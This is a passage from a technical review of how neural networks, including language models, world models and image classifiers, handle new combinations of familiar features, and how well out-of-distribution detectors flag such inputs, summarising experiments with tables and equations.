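Separate networks need 300% to 600% more parameters, while separate first layers need only 6% to 16% more. Both variants require someone to name the features in advance. The strict marking makes the low scores in the first column look worse than they are. If a model gets each of six features right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right only 26% of the time.

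More data of the same kind may not help either. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training images separately from the number of combinations they covered, and found that covering more combinations improved generalization but simply adding images did not. With enough combinations, a network's internal representation became roughly a sum of one part per feature, the kind of structure the theory in the previous section requires. DINO and CLIP, two large pretrained image models, had this structure only in part, and did better than chance but not perfectly on new combinations.

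### Chains of operations

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* uses short programs instead of images. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the names of several operations and a string of six letters, and must output the result of applying the operations to the string in order. "Direct" models learn only from final results, while "step-by-step" models also learn from the result after each operation.

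The cleanest version uses six operations, each of which replaces every letter with another according to its own random table. Training covers 80% of the possible sequences of operations, and testing covers the other 20%. Direct models got 0% of the new sequences right, even when a sequence had only two operations, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. The direct models were 90% to 100% accurate when they applied their training sequences to new letter strings, so they had learned those sequences well but could not recombine the operations.

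Direct models seemed to do much better with other operations, such as sorting the letters or picking out the vowels, because different sequences of operations can compute the same function. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the two steps in reverse order. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence agreed with a training sequence on at least 1% of inputs, and 70% when all of them did. With a laxer test for leaks, which removes only sequences that agree on 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% on supposedly new functions.

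A benchmark can therefore contain new sequences of names but require no new computation. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model, showed the same effect when fine-tuned to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the tested functions, and only minimally otherwise.

The study also measures two ways in which operations can occur differently in training and testing. For sequences of length $k$, with $T_j$ the operation in position $j$, they are

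$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\bigr),\qquad D_{\text{pair}}=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{test}}(T,T')\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T,T')\bigr).$$

$T$ and $T'$ are neighbouring operations, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of test to training probability over the test distribution. Suppose operation A comes first in 90% of training sequences and 10% of test sequences, and operation B comes first in the rest. The divergence for that position is about 1.76. If a pair occurs in testing but never in training, the pairwise measure is infinite unless one smooths the probabilities.

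Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ grew, for both step-by-step and direct models. With the random letter tables, however, shifting the pair frequencies lowered accuracy only in the extreme cases where the training data lacked some of the tested pairs. This is some evidence that, at least for these tasks, leaving a pair out of training has a different kind of effect from making it rare.

### World models

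Nam and colleagues trained world models on an expert's runs in the block-pushing task Push-T, then had a planner use the models' predictions in other tasks. These include Avoid-T, where the agent must keep clear of the block; Stack-T, where it must lay the T-shaped block across the target at the opposite angle; and Anti-goal, where it must push the block away from the target. The table shows how often the planner succeeded.

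| World model | Push-T (training task) | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% | 56.7% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 14.0% |
| Predictor given true positions | 92.7% | 100.0% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The first four models work from camera images. The last receives the exact positions of the agent and the block, and it never failed on Avoid-T, so predicting free movement in new state-action pairings is easy enough once the state is known. The camera-based models must first interpret images of arrangements that the expert never produced, and three of the four did far worse on Avoid-T than on the training task.

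Sensorimotor World Model is the exception, as it kept its full success rate on Avoid-T. It uses the same kind of network as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer which action the agent took between two successive states. This forces its representation to keep information about the effects of actions, which probably explains the Avoid-T result. The extra training did not help on Stack-T, where the model's success rate fell more than LeWorldModel's.

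When the agent has to push the block, even exact positions are not enough. The last model's average five-step prediction error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, although the Push-T error was very small. The effect of a push depends on the relative positions of the agent and the block, so it isn't a sum of separate contributions, and the additive guarantees don't apply.

The tasks also differ in difficulty, so comparing success rates can't isolate the effect of new combinations. Success rates on some new tasks were higher than on the training task. For example, DINO-WM succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at the training task, moving a cube with a robot arm, and in 88.7% of attempts at a variant in which the arm moves without touching the cube.

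### Perfect accuracy without reusable parts

A model can answer correctly on new combinations without having learned the parts separately. *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025, revised 2026) constructs such a case. A network receives a picture of one coloured object on a black canvas and a signal for "left" or "up", and must draw the picture with the object moved six pixels in that direction. Shape, colour and action have two values each, making eight combinations. Training covers one of them and the three that differ from it in a single feature. If the features combined additively, these four would be just enough to determine the other four.

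Three of the test combinations differ from the nearest training combination in one feature, and the last differs in two. For the first three, a standard transformer drew about 40% of the pictures correctly, a convolutional network at most 10%, and a network designed to separate a picture into objects 1.3%. None of the networks drew any pictures correctly for the last combination. In the first test, nearly all of the convolutional network's errors showed the right object moved in the wrong direction, the one in which objects of that kind had moved in training.

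One network built by Dimitriadis and Samothrakis scored 100% on all the combinations. Its last layer can only copy whole rows and columns of the input picture to new places, so one can trace where each output pixel came from. Tracing the pixels showed that the network had moved the object correctly but had also moved large parts of the background, which is invisible in the output because the background is plain black. Copying whole rows and columns did not suit a second task, which required rotating the object by 90 or 180 degrees, and no network generalized to a meaningful degree on it.

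Shifting whole rows can itself be considered a reusable part, since it works for any shape and colour, which explains why the network got every moved object right. But the network had not learned which pixels belong to the object, so it would probably have failed on a patterned canvas. The perfect score was evidence about these eight combinations, and the researchers had to look inside the network to find out how far the result would generalise.

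### Large language models and the effect of scale

Such tests are harder to run on large language models because outsiders seldom know what the training text contained, so a combination that looks new may have appeared there many times. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model something that cannot have been in its training text and then asking it to combine the new pieces.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests whether language models can combine two separately learned operations on strings of digits. For example, shifting 26647378 one place to the left gives 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then gives 66747328. The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and learned a separate "soft prompt" for each operation, a block of 20 vectors placed in front of the input. When they put two blocks in front of the same input, each of the four models had an average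 accuracy between 0.9% and 6.4%. When they ran a model with the first block alone, then gave it the result with the second block, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. On the combined task, the largest model (7 billion parameters) scored lowest and the smallest (0.5 billion) scored highest.

Part of this failure occurs even without combining operations. An empty gap of 20 positions between a block and the digits disabled 63 of the 66 blocks tested. But after the researchers trained the smallest model's blocks to tolerate such insertions, the median accuracy on pairs was still 0.3%.

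Blocks did work together if they had been paired in training. Median accuracy for these pairs was 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. When the researchers replaced one block in the pair with another that performed the same operation and worked well alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. A person would treat the two blocks as the same value of a feature because they perform the same operation, but they are different inputs to the model. A pair that looks familiar on the researchers' list of features may therefore be new to the model.

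Ordinary instructions combine much better than soft prompts. In a related task, in which the model edits a record, the researchers also described each edit in words with two worked examples. Given these instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model made edits to different fields about as well in one pass as in two on 16 of 18 pairs, while soft prompts interfered with each other on all 18. The model still had trouble with pairs of edits whose order matters.

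Another approach is to assemble longer tasks from familiar pieces. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested language models on artificial web pages made of standard components. When the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%. The extra chances to fail on a longer task would explain only part of this drop. If each component failed independently at the rate implied by the three-component pages, Qwen3-8B would have succeeded on about 65% of the eight-component pages and GPT-4o-mini on about 92%. Longer pages may also be harder to read, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of new combinations.

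In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) change the input that each call to a model receives. In one set-up, the model writes code that splits a long input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model and combines the answers. After training only on short tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model in this set-up handled tasks 2 to 64 times as long, and it improved more on them than the same model trained without the set-up. The researchers attribute this to each call receiving a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new. They tested new lengths and new subjects, not combinations deliberately withheld from training.

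In three of these experiments, an intermediate result turned one unfamiliar problem into several familiar ones. Transformers that answered directly scored zero where those that worked step by step were nearly perfect, soft prompts failed in one call but worked in two, and splitting long inputs let training on short tasks carry over.

The evidence on scale is mixed. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites research in which larger models and more data led to generalization to new combinations of tasks, provided that training covered enough combinations. It also cites research in which coverage was not always sufficient. In the soft-prompt experiment, size brought no improvement. The near-zero scores for direct answers are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger or newer than the language models with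 published scores here and usually write out intermediate steps. Scale seems to help mainly when it brings more varied combinations or more intermediate steps, and nothing here suggests that size alone closes the gap.

### Why the errors can be confident

A wrong answer does less harm if the model is visibly unsure of it. Whether it is unsure depends on how it uses the features, and a model with two cues is enough to show why. Each cue $x_1$ and $x_2$ is either −1 or +1, and in training they always agree. The model computes a logit and turns it into the probability of the positive class:

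$$\text{logit}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{logit}}}.$$

Suppose training leads to a logit of 6, or a probability of 0.998, when both cues are positive. This fixes the sum of the weights at 6 but not the size of each. The table shows what happens when the cues conflict for the first time, with $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=-1$.

| Weights | Logit in training (both cues positive) | Logit in the conflict | Probability in the conflict |
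|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 6 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 7 and −1 | 6 | 8 | 0.9997 |

All four models give identical answers on all the training data, so no test on similar data can tell them apart. Only the first gives an uncertain prediction when the cues conflict. The second uses both cues, but the weaker one barely affects its confidence. Its probability falls below 0.9 only if the two weights are within about 2.2 of each other, such as 4 and 2. The third model's output is the same as in training, so no score computed from its logit can reveal the conflict. The last model is more confident than on any training example. If the label depends on the second cue, the last three models are wrong with high confidence.

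How training divides the weight between the cues depends on which is easier to learn. Suppose the first cue is stronger, with values $-s$ and $+s$. Because the cues always agree, each step of ordinary gradient descent from zero weights changes $w_1$ by $s$ times as much as $w_2$. The first cue's contribution to the logit is $w_1$ times $s$, so it grows $s^2$ times as fast as the second cue's. With $s$ at about 2.2, the contributions end up at 5 and 1, so the first cue supplies five sixths of the logit when the cues agree. When they conflict, the model is 98% confident in the class the first cue indicates.

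Deep networks are more complicated, but they too tend to rely on the features they learn most easily, which is known as simplicity bias. In a photograph, a large area of water may be easier to learn than the shape of a beak, so the background is a likely shortcut.

Nam and colleagues prove that a world model can ignore the supplied action and still have zero error on the training data if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. This corresponds to weights of 6 and 0, with the state as the first cue and the action as the second. They also tested a trained model for this by feeding it nine different actions in the same state and measuring how much its internal prediction changed. The change was smaller where the expert's behaviour was most uniform, such as during the approach to the block. This suggests that the model had partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects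 of actions, though a small change does not prove that the predictions are wrong.

### Cases in widely used language models

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe errors of this kind in language models that people use. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Incidental features of a dataset, such as its formatting or vocabulary, can then trigger that behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

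Claude's training data is not public, so outsiders can't check what was missing from it. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, have published its training data, and Murray and colleagues traced several errors to that data. Murray and colleagues write about spurious correlations, not combinations of features, so the verdicts in this table are an interpretation.

| Error in Tülu 3 | What the data contain | New combination? |
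|---|---|---|
| Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod | About 250 questions of the form "When did X invent Y?" with false premises, which the model learns to reject | Probably, within the later training data |
| Writes code when a request uses formal words | "Elucidate" about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | No, a strong correlation |
| Invents the output of a software tool when a maths problem contains LaTeX, a typesetting code | One maths dataset with LaTeX in 23% of prompts and a Python library in 65% of answers | Probably not |
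| Answers logic puzzles too briefly when they are laid out like data-extraction tasks | Extraction tasks in that layout that ask for "yes" or "no" | Possibly, but there is no published count |

The invention questions are the clearest case. The two features are the form of the question and whether its premise is true. The model learned to reject false premises in questions of this form. It saw many true statements elsewhere, but apparently few or no questions of this form with true premises. Murray and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on altered data. Adding questions with the missing combination, or removing some of the questions with false premises, made the models reject true facts less often. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as the dataset was meant to teach them to do.

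Llama 3.1's original training data almost certainly included true answers to questions about inventions, so the combination was new only relative to the much smaller dataset used later. A model trained in stages has more than one training distribution, and what it learns in the last stage can override what it learned in the first.

In the logic-puzzle case, the researchers changed only the layout of 1,500 questions. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, was hardly affected, so it is unlikely that the new layout was simply harder to read. For maths problems, adding LaTeX increased the use of the Python library by half and lowered accuracy. This behaviour persisted after a later round of training that rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

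Murray and colleagues found these errors with an automated search that recombines features of prompts and keeps the combinations that produce the worst responses. The search's success rates therefore don't show how often ordinary users encounter such errors. But the errors didn't depend solely on the prompts' exact wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompts from nine of these searches in 20 ways each, the models still made errors in tens of percent of their responses in most of the searches.

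## Whether standard detectors notice new combinations

When a model is confidently wrong about a new combination, a separate detector might still flag the input. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing detectors miss new combinations, whether they score a whole image at once or each region separately. The claim is plausible because researchers designed these detectors for unfamiliar objects, and a new combination contains none. But detectors compute their scores from different quantities, some of which can change when familiar features first appear together.

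### What each kind of score could register

Maximum softmax probability and energy depend only on the classifier's logits. They are likely to flag a gull in a forest if the classifier gives the bird and the background similar weight, but not if it relies on the background. A foggy forest is also a new combination if forests and fog appeared only separately in training, but it creates no conflict between labels.

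Distance scores depend on what the internal representation contains. Suppose it consists of two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land), each varying between images with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the 56 waterbirds over land are removed from the training set, a typical image of that combination has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16.8 from the nearest class mean, compared with 0.04 for a typical landbird over land. A detector would flag it, but a typical landbird over water, which does occur in training, scores 15.2, so the distance hardly separates a new combination from a rare one. If the network keeps only the background number, a typical waterbird over land scores 0.04, the same as a landbird over land.

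The nearest-neighbour score separates rare combinations from new ones much better in this example. A landbird over water has 184 training images of the same kind, so the 50th closest image is about 0.2 away. For a waterbird over land, the 50th closest is more than 1 away, because that image has to come from another group. This advantage also disappears if the representation omits the bird.

Industrial inspection often uses detectors that score small regions of a picture. PatchCore, a common one, stores representations of regions from normal pictures and measures how far the representation of each region in a new picture is from the closest stored one. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen, 2023) points out that such methods judge a picture by its unusual regions, so they work poorly on unusual combinations of normal regions. For example, if a bag should hold two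 nuts and two washers, a bag with three nuts and one washer has no region that looks wrong.

A density model could in principle detect any new combination of features, but it may also give an input a low density just because one feature has a rare value.

### Parts in impossible places

Liu, Chang and colleagues built two tests for new arrangements of familiar parts. For the first, they had an image generator draw objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. They generated the normal pictures with the same random seed and the same prompt, changing only the part's position, and removed pictures by hand if the part itself looked substantially different. For the second, they grouped ImageNet classes with similar parts, such as barber chair, folding chair and rocking chair. They then treated each class in turn as the known one and the others in its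 group as outliers.

All the detectors used CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the equivalent of maximum softmax probability for CLIP. It compares the image's representation $z$ with the representation $t_y$ of a caption such as "a photo of a cup" for each known class, and takes the highest resulting probability:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_y\frac{\exp\langle z,t_y\rangle}{\sum_{y'}\exp\langle z,t_{y'}\rangle},$$

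where $\langle z,t_y\rangle$ is the cosine similarity. The table gives AUROC on the two tests and on two others from the same study. The ordinary outliers are photographs of scenes, plants and textures outside the ImageNet classes, and the bird test uses species that were not among the known ones.

| Detector | Ordinary outliers | New bird species | Regrouped classes | Parts in impossible places |
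|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 84.6% | 77.5% | 68.3% | 59.6% |
| Energy | 81.5% | 76.9% | 65.5% | 59.1% |
| MCM | 90.2% | 75.4% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 61.9% | 63.4% | 55.6% | 76.3% |

On the impossible pictures, MCM had an FPR95 of 95.5% and energy 93.8%, close to the 95% expected from a score that carries no information. Most of the other standard detectors did about as badly, including several that use extra captions to describe possible outliers. ViM was the exception, at 55.4%. It was the worst of the four on ordinary outliers and the best here, so standard detectors don't all fail on the same inputs.

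ViM measures the part of the representation outside the main directions of variation, and an odd arrangement may change that part in ways the class scores don't capture. But ViM could also be responding to small flaws that the generator may have left because impossible objects are hard to draw. The normal pictures are synthetic too, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising generated images. But both sets of prompts asked for a "surreal industrial design prototype", so even the normal cups may look strange, which would make the two sets harder to tell apart.

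MCM's low score is also partly reasonable. A cup with its handle on the inside is still a cup, and "a photo of a cup" may be the best available caption. MCM measures how well the picture matches one of the class names compared with the others, and moving the handle doesn't necessarily change that.

The regrouped classes are weaker evidence. Nine of the 13 standard detectors with a published AUROC scored between 68% and 70%, far below MCM's 90% on ordinary outliers. But the test counts a rocking chair as new when only barber chairs are known, and the two differ in more than the arrangement of their parts. A unicycle has one wheel fewer than a bicycle, and a wooden spoon differs from most ladles in material. Liu, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this test mixes arrangement with other differences. MCM also drops to 75% on new bird species, so any outliers that closely resemble the known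 classes would probably cause much of its decline.

Their own detector, which checks how an object's parts fit together, reached 94.2% on the impossible pictures and 75.4% on the regrouped classes.

### Industrial products with the wrong parts

MVTec LOCO is a widely used benchmark for detecting logical anomalies, in which the parts of an image are each intact but wrong in number, position or combination. MVTec, the company that publishes it, says the dataset has 3,644 images in five categories. The test images include 561 with logical anomalies and 432 with structural ones, such as scratches, dents and contamination. Detectors train only on normal images.

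General-purpose detectors do much worse on LOCO than on MVTec AD, an older dataset with mainly structural anomalies. Zhang, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *LogiCo*, report 99.1% for PatchCore on the older dataset and 75.6% on LOCO. Dinomaly, the best on LOCO of the four general-purpose detectors they compared, scored 99.6% and 83.4%. LOCO's structural anomalies are also harder, so logical anomalies don't explain the whole drop. On the structural anomalies, Cohen and colleagues report 78.9% for PatchCore, *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 82.0%, and *LogicAD* (2025) reports 89.3%. These figures are about 10 to 20 points above PatchCore's 69.0% on logical anomalies.

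The gap also varies by category. The last column below gives results for a simpler method that Cohen and colleagues compared with their own. This method averages the internal representation over the whole picture and measures how far that average is from the averages for normal pictures.

| Category | PatchCore, structural | PatchCore, logical | Averaged representation, logical |
|---|---|---|---|
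| Breakfast box | 74.8% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| Juice bottle | 86.7% | 83.7% | 98.0% |
| Pushpins | 77.6% | 62.2% | 63.5% |
| Screw bag | 86.6% | 55.3% | 65.0% |
| Splicing connectors | 68.7% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| Average | 78.9% | 69.0% | 79.7% |

On screw bags, PatchCore detects damaged parts well but performs close to chance on logical anomalies, as expected from a detector that scores regions separately. On breakfast boxes, it does slightly better on logical anomalies than on structural ones. The averaged representation scores almost 11 points higher than PatchCore without explicitly checking how parts combine. An average reflects roughly how much of each part a picture contains, so swapping a washer for a nut changes it, though only slightly when the parts are small.

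Sugawara and Imamura (2024), in *PUAD*, explain why detectors that look for a suspicious place miss some of these anomalies. If one screw is missing from a bag of loose parts, the error has no particular location in the image. They call such anomalies "unpicturable". When they added a Mahalanobis score on an averaged representation to EfficientAD, a detector that works from a map of suspicious places, its AUROC on screw bags rose from 69.4% to 81.1%. However, in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), switching on a detector's components for logical anomalies lowered its score on MVTec AD from 99.1% to 78.4%.

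It is less clear how many of the 561 logical anomalies are new combinations in the strict sense. *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives missing components and wrong quantities as examples of logical anomalies. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) illustrates them with missing banana chips and almonds, compartments with too many pushpins, and the wrong numbers of long and short screws. The verdicts below come from applying the definition of a new combination to examples like these.

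| Anomaly | New combination of known values? |
|---|---|
| A box without banana chips | No, if every normal box has them: "no banana chips" is a new value |
| Two pushpins in a compartment that should hold one | No: the count is a new value |
| Three nuts and one washer instead of two of each | No if the features are counts, yes if each part's type is a feature and values are pooled |
| A permitted object in the wrong place | Depends on whether object and place are separate features |
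| One object's colour does not match another object's length | Yes, if that colour and that length each occur in normal images |

Only the mismatch of colour and length clearly resembles a waterbird over land. Much of the rest seems to be missing or extra parts, so PatchCore's 69.0% is mainly evidence that region scores do not reliably capture counts and arrangement.

### Pictures with two objects or no bird

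The BROAD benchmark by Guille-Escuret and colleagues includes 2,000 photographs that each show objects from at least two known classes, such as a cup beside a laptop. The table compares AUROC on these photographs with AUROC on new classes for two networks trained on ImageNet.

| Score | Vision transformer, new classes | Vision transformer, two objects | ResNet-50, new classes | ResNet-50, two objects |
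|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 71.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 71.3% | 73.8% | 61.6% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 68.5% | 81.6% | 49.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 38.9% |

On the vision transformer, the four scores rank in exactly the opposite order for pictures with two objects as for new classes. On ResNet-50, pictures with two objects get more normal Mahalanobis scores than ordinary pictures do. The two-object photographs come from a different collection than ImageNet, which could have affected the results, but these scores reached only 51% to 58% on a control set from that collection with one known class per picture.

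Softmax probability likely does comparatively well because it is split between the two objects. If the cup and the laptop each produce a logit of 10 and all other logits are low, each gets a probability of about 50%. A gull in a forest causes no such split if the classifier relies on only one of the features. It is also uncertain how many of the pairs are new, since Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many ImageNet pictures themselves show several classes.

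In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2022) trained classifiers on the bird images, with 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird over its usual background. They then tested the energy score on landscapes of land and water without birds, and on unrelated pictures such as photographs of house numbers. As the correlation rose from 50% to 90%, the FPR95 rose from 59.9% to 74.4% for the landscapes and from 15.3% to 43.9% for the house numbers. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points for the landscapes.

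A landscape without a bird contains a new value, "no bird", rather than a new combination of familiar values, but the experiment still shows how a shortcut can hide an outlier. The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". With the Mahalanobis distance at the 70% setting, the average FPR95 fell to 0.8% on unrelated pictures but was still 69.4% on the landscapes. So a representation can separate house numbers from birds almost perfectly and still fail to separate an empty lake from waterbirds. A waterbird over land also has a familiar background, so detectors will probably miss it in the same way if the classifier relies on the background, though this experiment did not test that.

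### Contrary evidence from language tasks

In *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021) tested detectors on SCAN, where a network turns commands into actions, and on CFQ, where it turns questions into database queries. They compared several measures of the network's uncertainty, including the average entropy of its output. At each step $i$ of an output of length $T$, the network gives a probability to every possible next word $v$, and the average entropy is

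$$-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v).$$

Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many words. The researchers also averaged the probabilities of five separately trained networks before computing the entropy. The table shows how well the average entropy distinguished new combinations from inputs of familiar kinds that the networks had not trained on.

| Test | Accuracy of one transformer | AUROC, one transformer | AUROC, five transformers |
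|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 0.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 90.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 0.0% | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| SCAN, high compound divergence | 1.7% | 88.1% | 96.8% |
| CFQ, high compound divergence | 17.0% | 92.9% | 95.9% |

These are good scores from a plain uncertainty measure, so standard detectors do not always miss new combinations. The CFQ result is the most relevant because CFQ's hardest splits change which parts occur together while keeping the frequency of each part almost the same. As a check, a random split of SCAN gave an AUROC of 50%, the expected score when there is nothing new to detect.

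The "jump" result is harder to interpret because every test command contains that word, which appeared only on its own in training. Lukovnikov and colleagues suspected that the transformer was reacting to the word's position, so they ran another test with extra examples that put "jump" in all the other positions. Detection was slightly worse but still good. At a threshold that caught 90% of the new commands, the detector wrongly flagged 4.6% of the familiar ones.

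The reason uncertainty works so much better here than on the impossible cups is not settled. One likely explanation is that small drops in confidence compound over a sequence. If the network's probability for each chosen word falls from 99% to 90%, a single-word answer still looks confident, but the probability of a ten-word answer falls from 90% to 35%. An ensemble adds evidence when its members have learned different ways to handle the same training data, but if they have all learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer.

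Most of these tests can't distinguish detecting a new combination from detecting a mistake, because the transformers got almost all the new inputs wrong. The "turn left" test can, because the transformer answered 90% of those commands correctly. If the threshold flags 90% of the new commands, at least eight in nine of those flagged have correct answers. That result would suit a researcher who wants to find new combinations, but an operator who discarded every flagged answer would lose mostly correct ones.

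The problem is reversed for the longer sequences, which the transformer always got wrong but detected poorly. Catching 90% of them meant also flagging 61.5% of the familiar commands. A recurrent network got 12.1% of them right and detected them much better, with an AUROC of 93.6%.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that using a classifier to detect outliers is flawed in principle, even when it does well on particular benchmarks. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart. Distance scores measure whether the input has an unusual representation, and output scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

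In one experiment, a network was trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and a Mahalanobis detector was tested on flagging dogs. Its AUROC was 53.7%, because the training task did not require the features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet models, common output scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. To estimate how well any detector could do with a given representation, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on normal images and outliers, though a real detector would not have the outliers in advance. Even with the largest model, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance improved by over ten points on average when they kept only the directions that best revealed the outliers. But the best directions for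 one set of outliers were poor for others, so choosing them requires knowing which outliers to expect.

These experiments used new classes and other datasets, but the argument also applies to new combinations. A classifier that has learned to ignore backgrounds should give the same output for a gull in a forest as for a gull at sea, so its output can't reveal that the combination is new. Li and colleagues point out that researchers design networks to be unaffected by changes that leave the label intact, which conflicts with using the output to detect those changes. An operator would want no warning in this case. The lack of a warning is dangerous when the classifier relies on the background, but the operator can't tell the two cases apart from outside.

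One of their objections seems weaker for new combinations. They argue that uncertainty about a model's parameters, which ensembles try to capture, vanishes with unlimited training data even though outliers still exist. But if two cues always agree in training, no amount of training data can determine how much weight each should have. A method that fully represented this uncertainty would keep every possible division of the weight, so its predictions would remain uncertain whenever the cues conflict. Its predictions could be justifiably confident where the known combinations determine the missing answer. Ordinary ensembles don't fully represent this uncertainty, because separately trained networks may all give more weight to the easier cue.

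Li and colleagues also criticise density models because the training density $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine the chance that an input is an outlier. By Bayes' rule, that chance depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$. In one test, a density model of ImageNet representations got steadily better at detecting outliers as they made it fit the training data progressively worse.

The missing piece is a description of the outliers, and for new combinations there is a natural one: the same feature values, combined independently. The ratio is then

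$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)}=\frac{\prod_i p_i(x_i)}{p(x)},$$

whose logarithm is the dependence term with its sign reversed. A detector that uses the dependence term therefore avoids this objection for one particular kind of outlier. It still needs a list of features and a way to read their values from the image, and a standard detector has neither.

### What image-text representations leave out

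CLIP learns from captions, which describe far more than a fixed list of classes, so one might expect it to register unusual combinations. It depends on whether the representation records which attribute belongs to which object. Suppose it were simply a sum of one part per word. A red cube beside a blue sphere would then get the same representation as a blue cube beside a red sphere:

$$u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}}=u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{sphere}}.$$

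No score computed from this sum could tell them apart. But with a single object, if training includes red cubes, blue cubes and red spheres, the sum for a blue sphere differs from the sum for every training image, so a distance score could still detect it. The additive structure that helps a model answer correctly on new combinations therefore hides them when the only change is which object has which attribute, but not in every case.

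CLIP's representation is only partly additive in this way, so the example is an extreme case. There is some evidence that CLIP represents position poorly. When Liu, Chang and colleagues asked a language model to list the parts of each object, they told it to leave out words for direction and position because they considered CLIP insensitive to them. MCM's near-random score on pictures with parts in impossible places is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that the information is absent. ViM reached 76.3% on the same pictures using CLIP's representation of the image. Unless ViM was responding to drawing flaws, that representation contains some information about the arrangement of parts that isn't used when it is compared with class names.

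### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use images with known features and hold some combinations out of training. Each feature value would be equally common in the training images, the test images with familiar combinations, and the test images with new ones. Three shapes and three colours are enough. In the design below, each shape and each colour appears in a third of the training images and a third of the images with new combinations.

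| | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | New | Training | Training |
| Ellipse | Training | New | Training |
| Heart | Training | Training | New |

A detector that added up how rare each value is would get an AUROC of exactly 50% here, because all values are equally common, so any better score must come from the combination. There are six ways to leave out three cells so that each row and column loses one, and a full experiment would train one classifier for each of the six. Every combination would then be new in two runs and familiar in four, so researchers could compare scores for the same picture when only its familiarity changes. This avoids the problem with the regrouped ImageNet classes, where the outliers also differ from the known images in other ways. Testing green shapes drawn by the same program would show whether a new value is easier to detect than a new combination.

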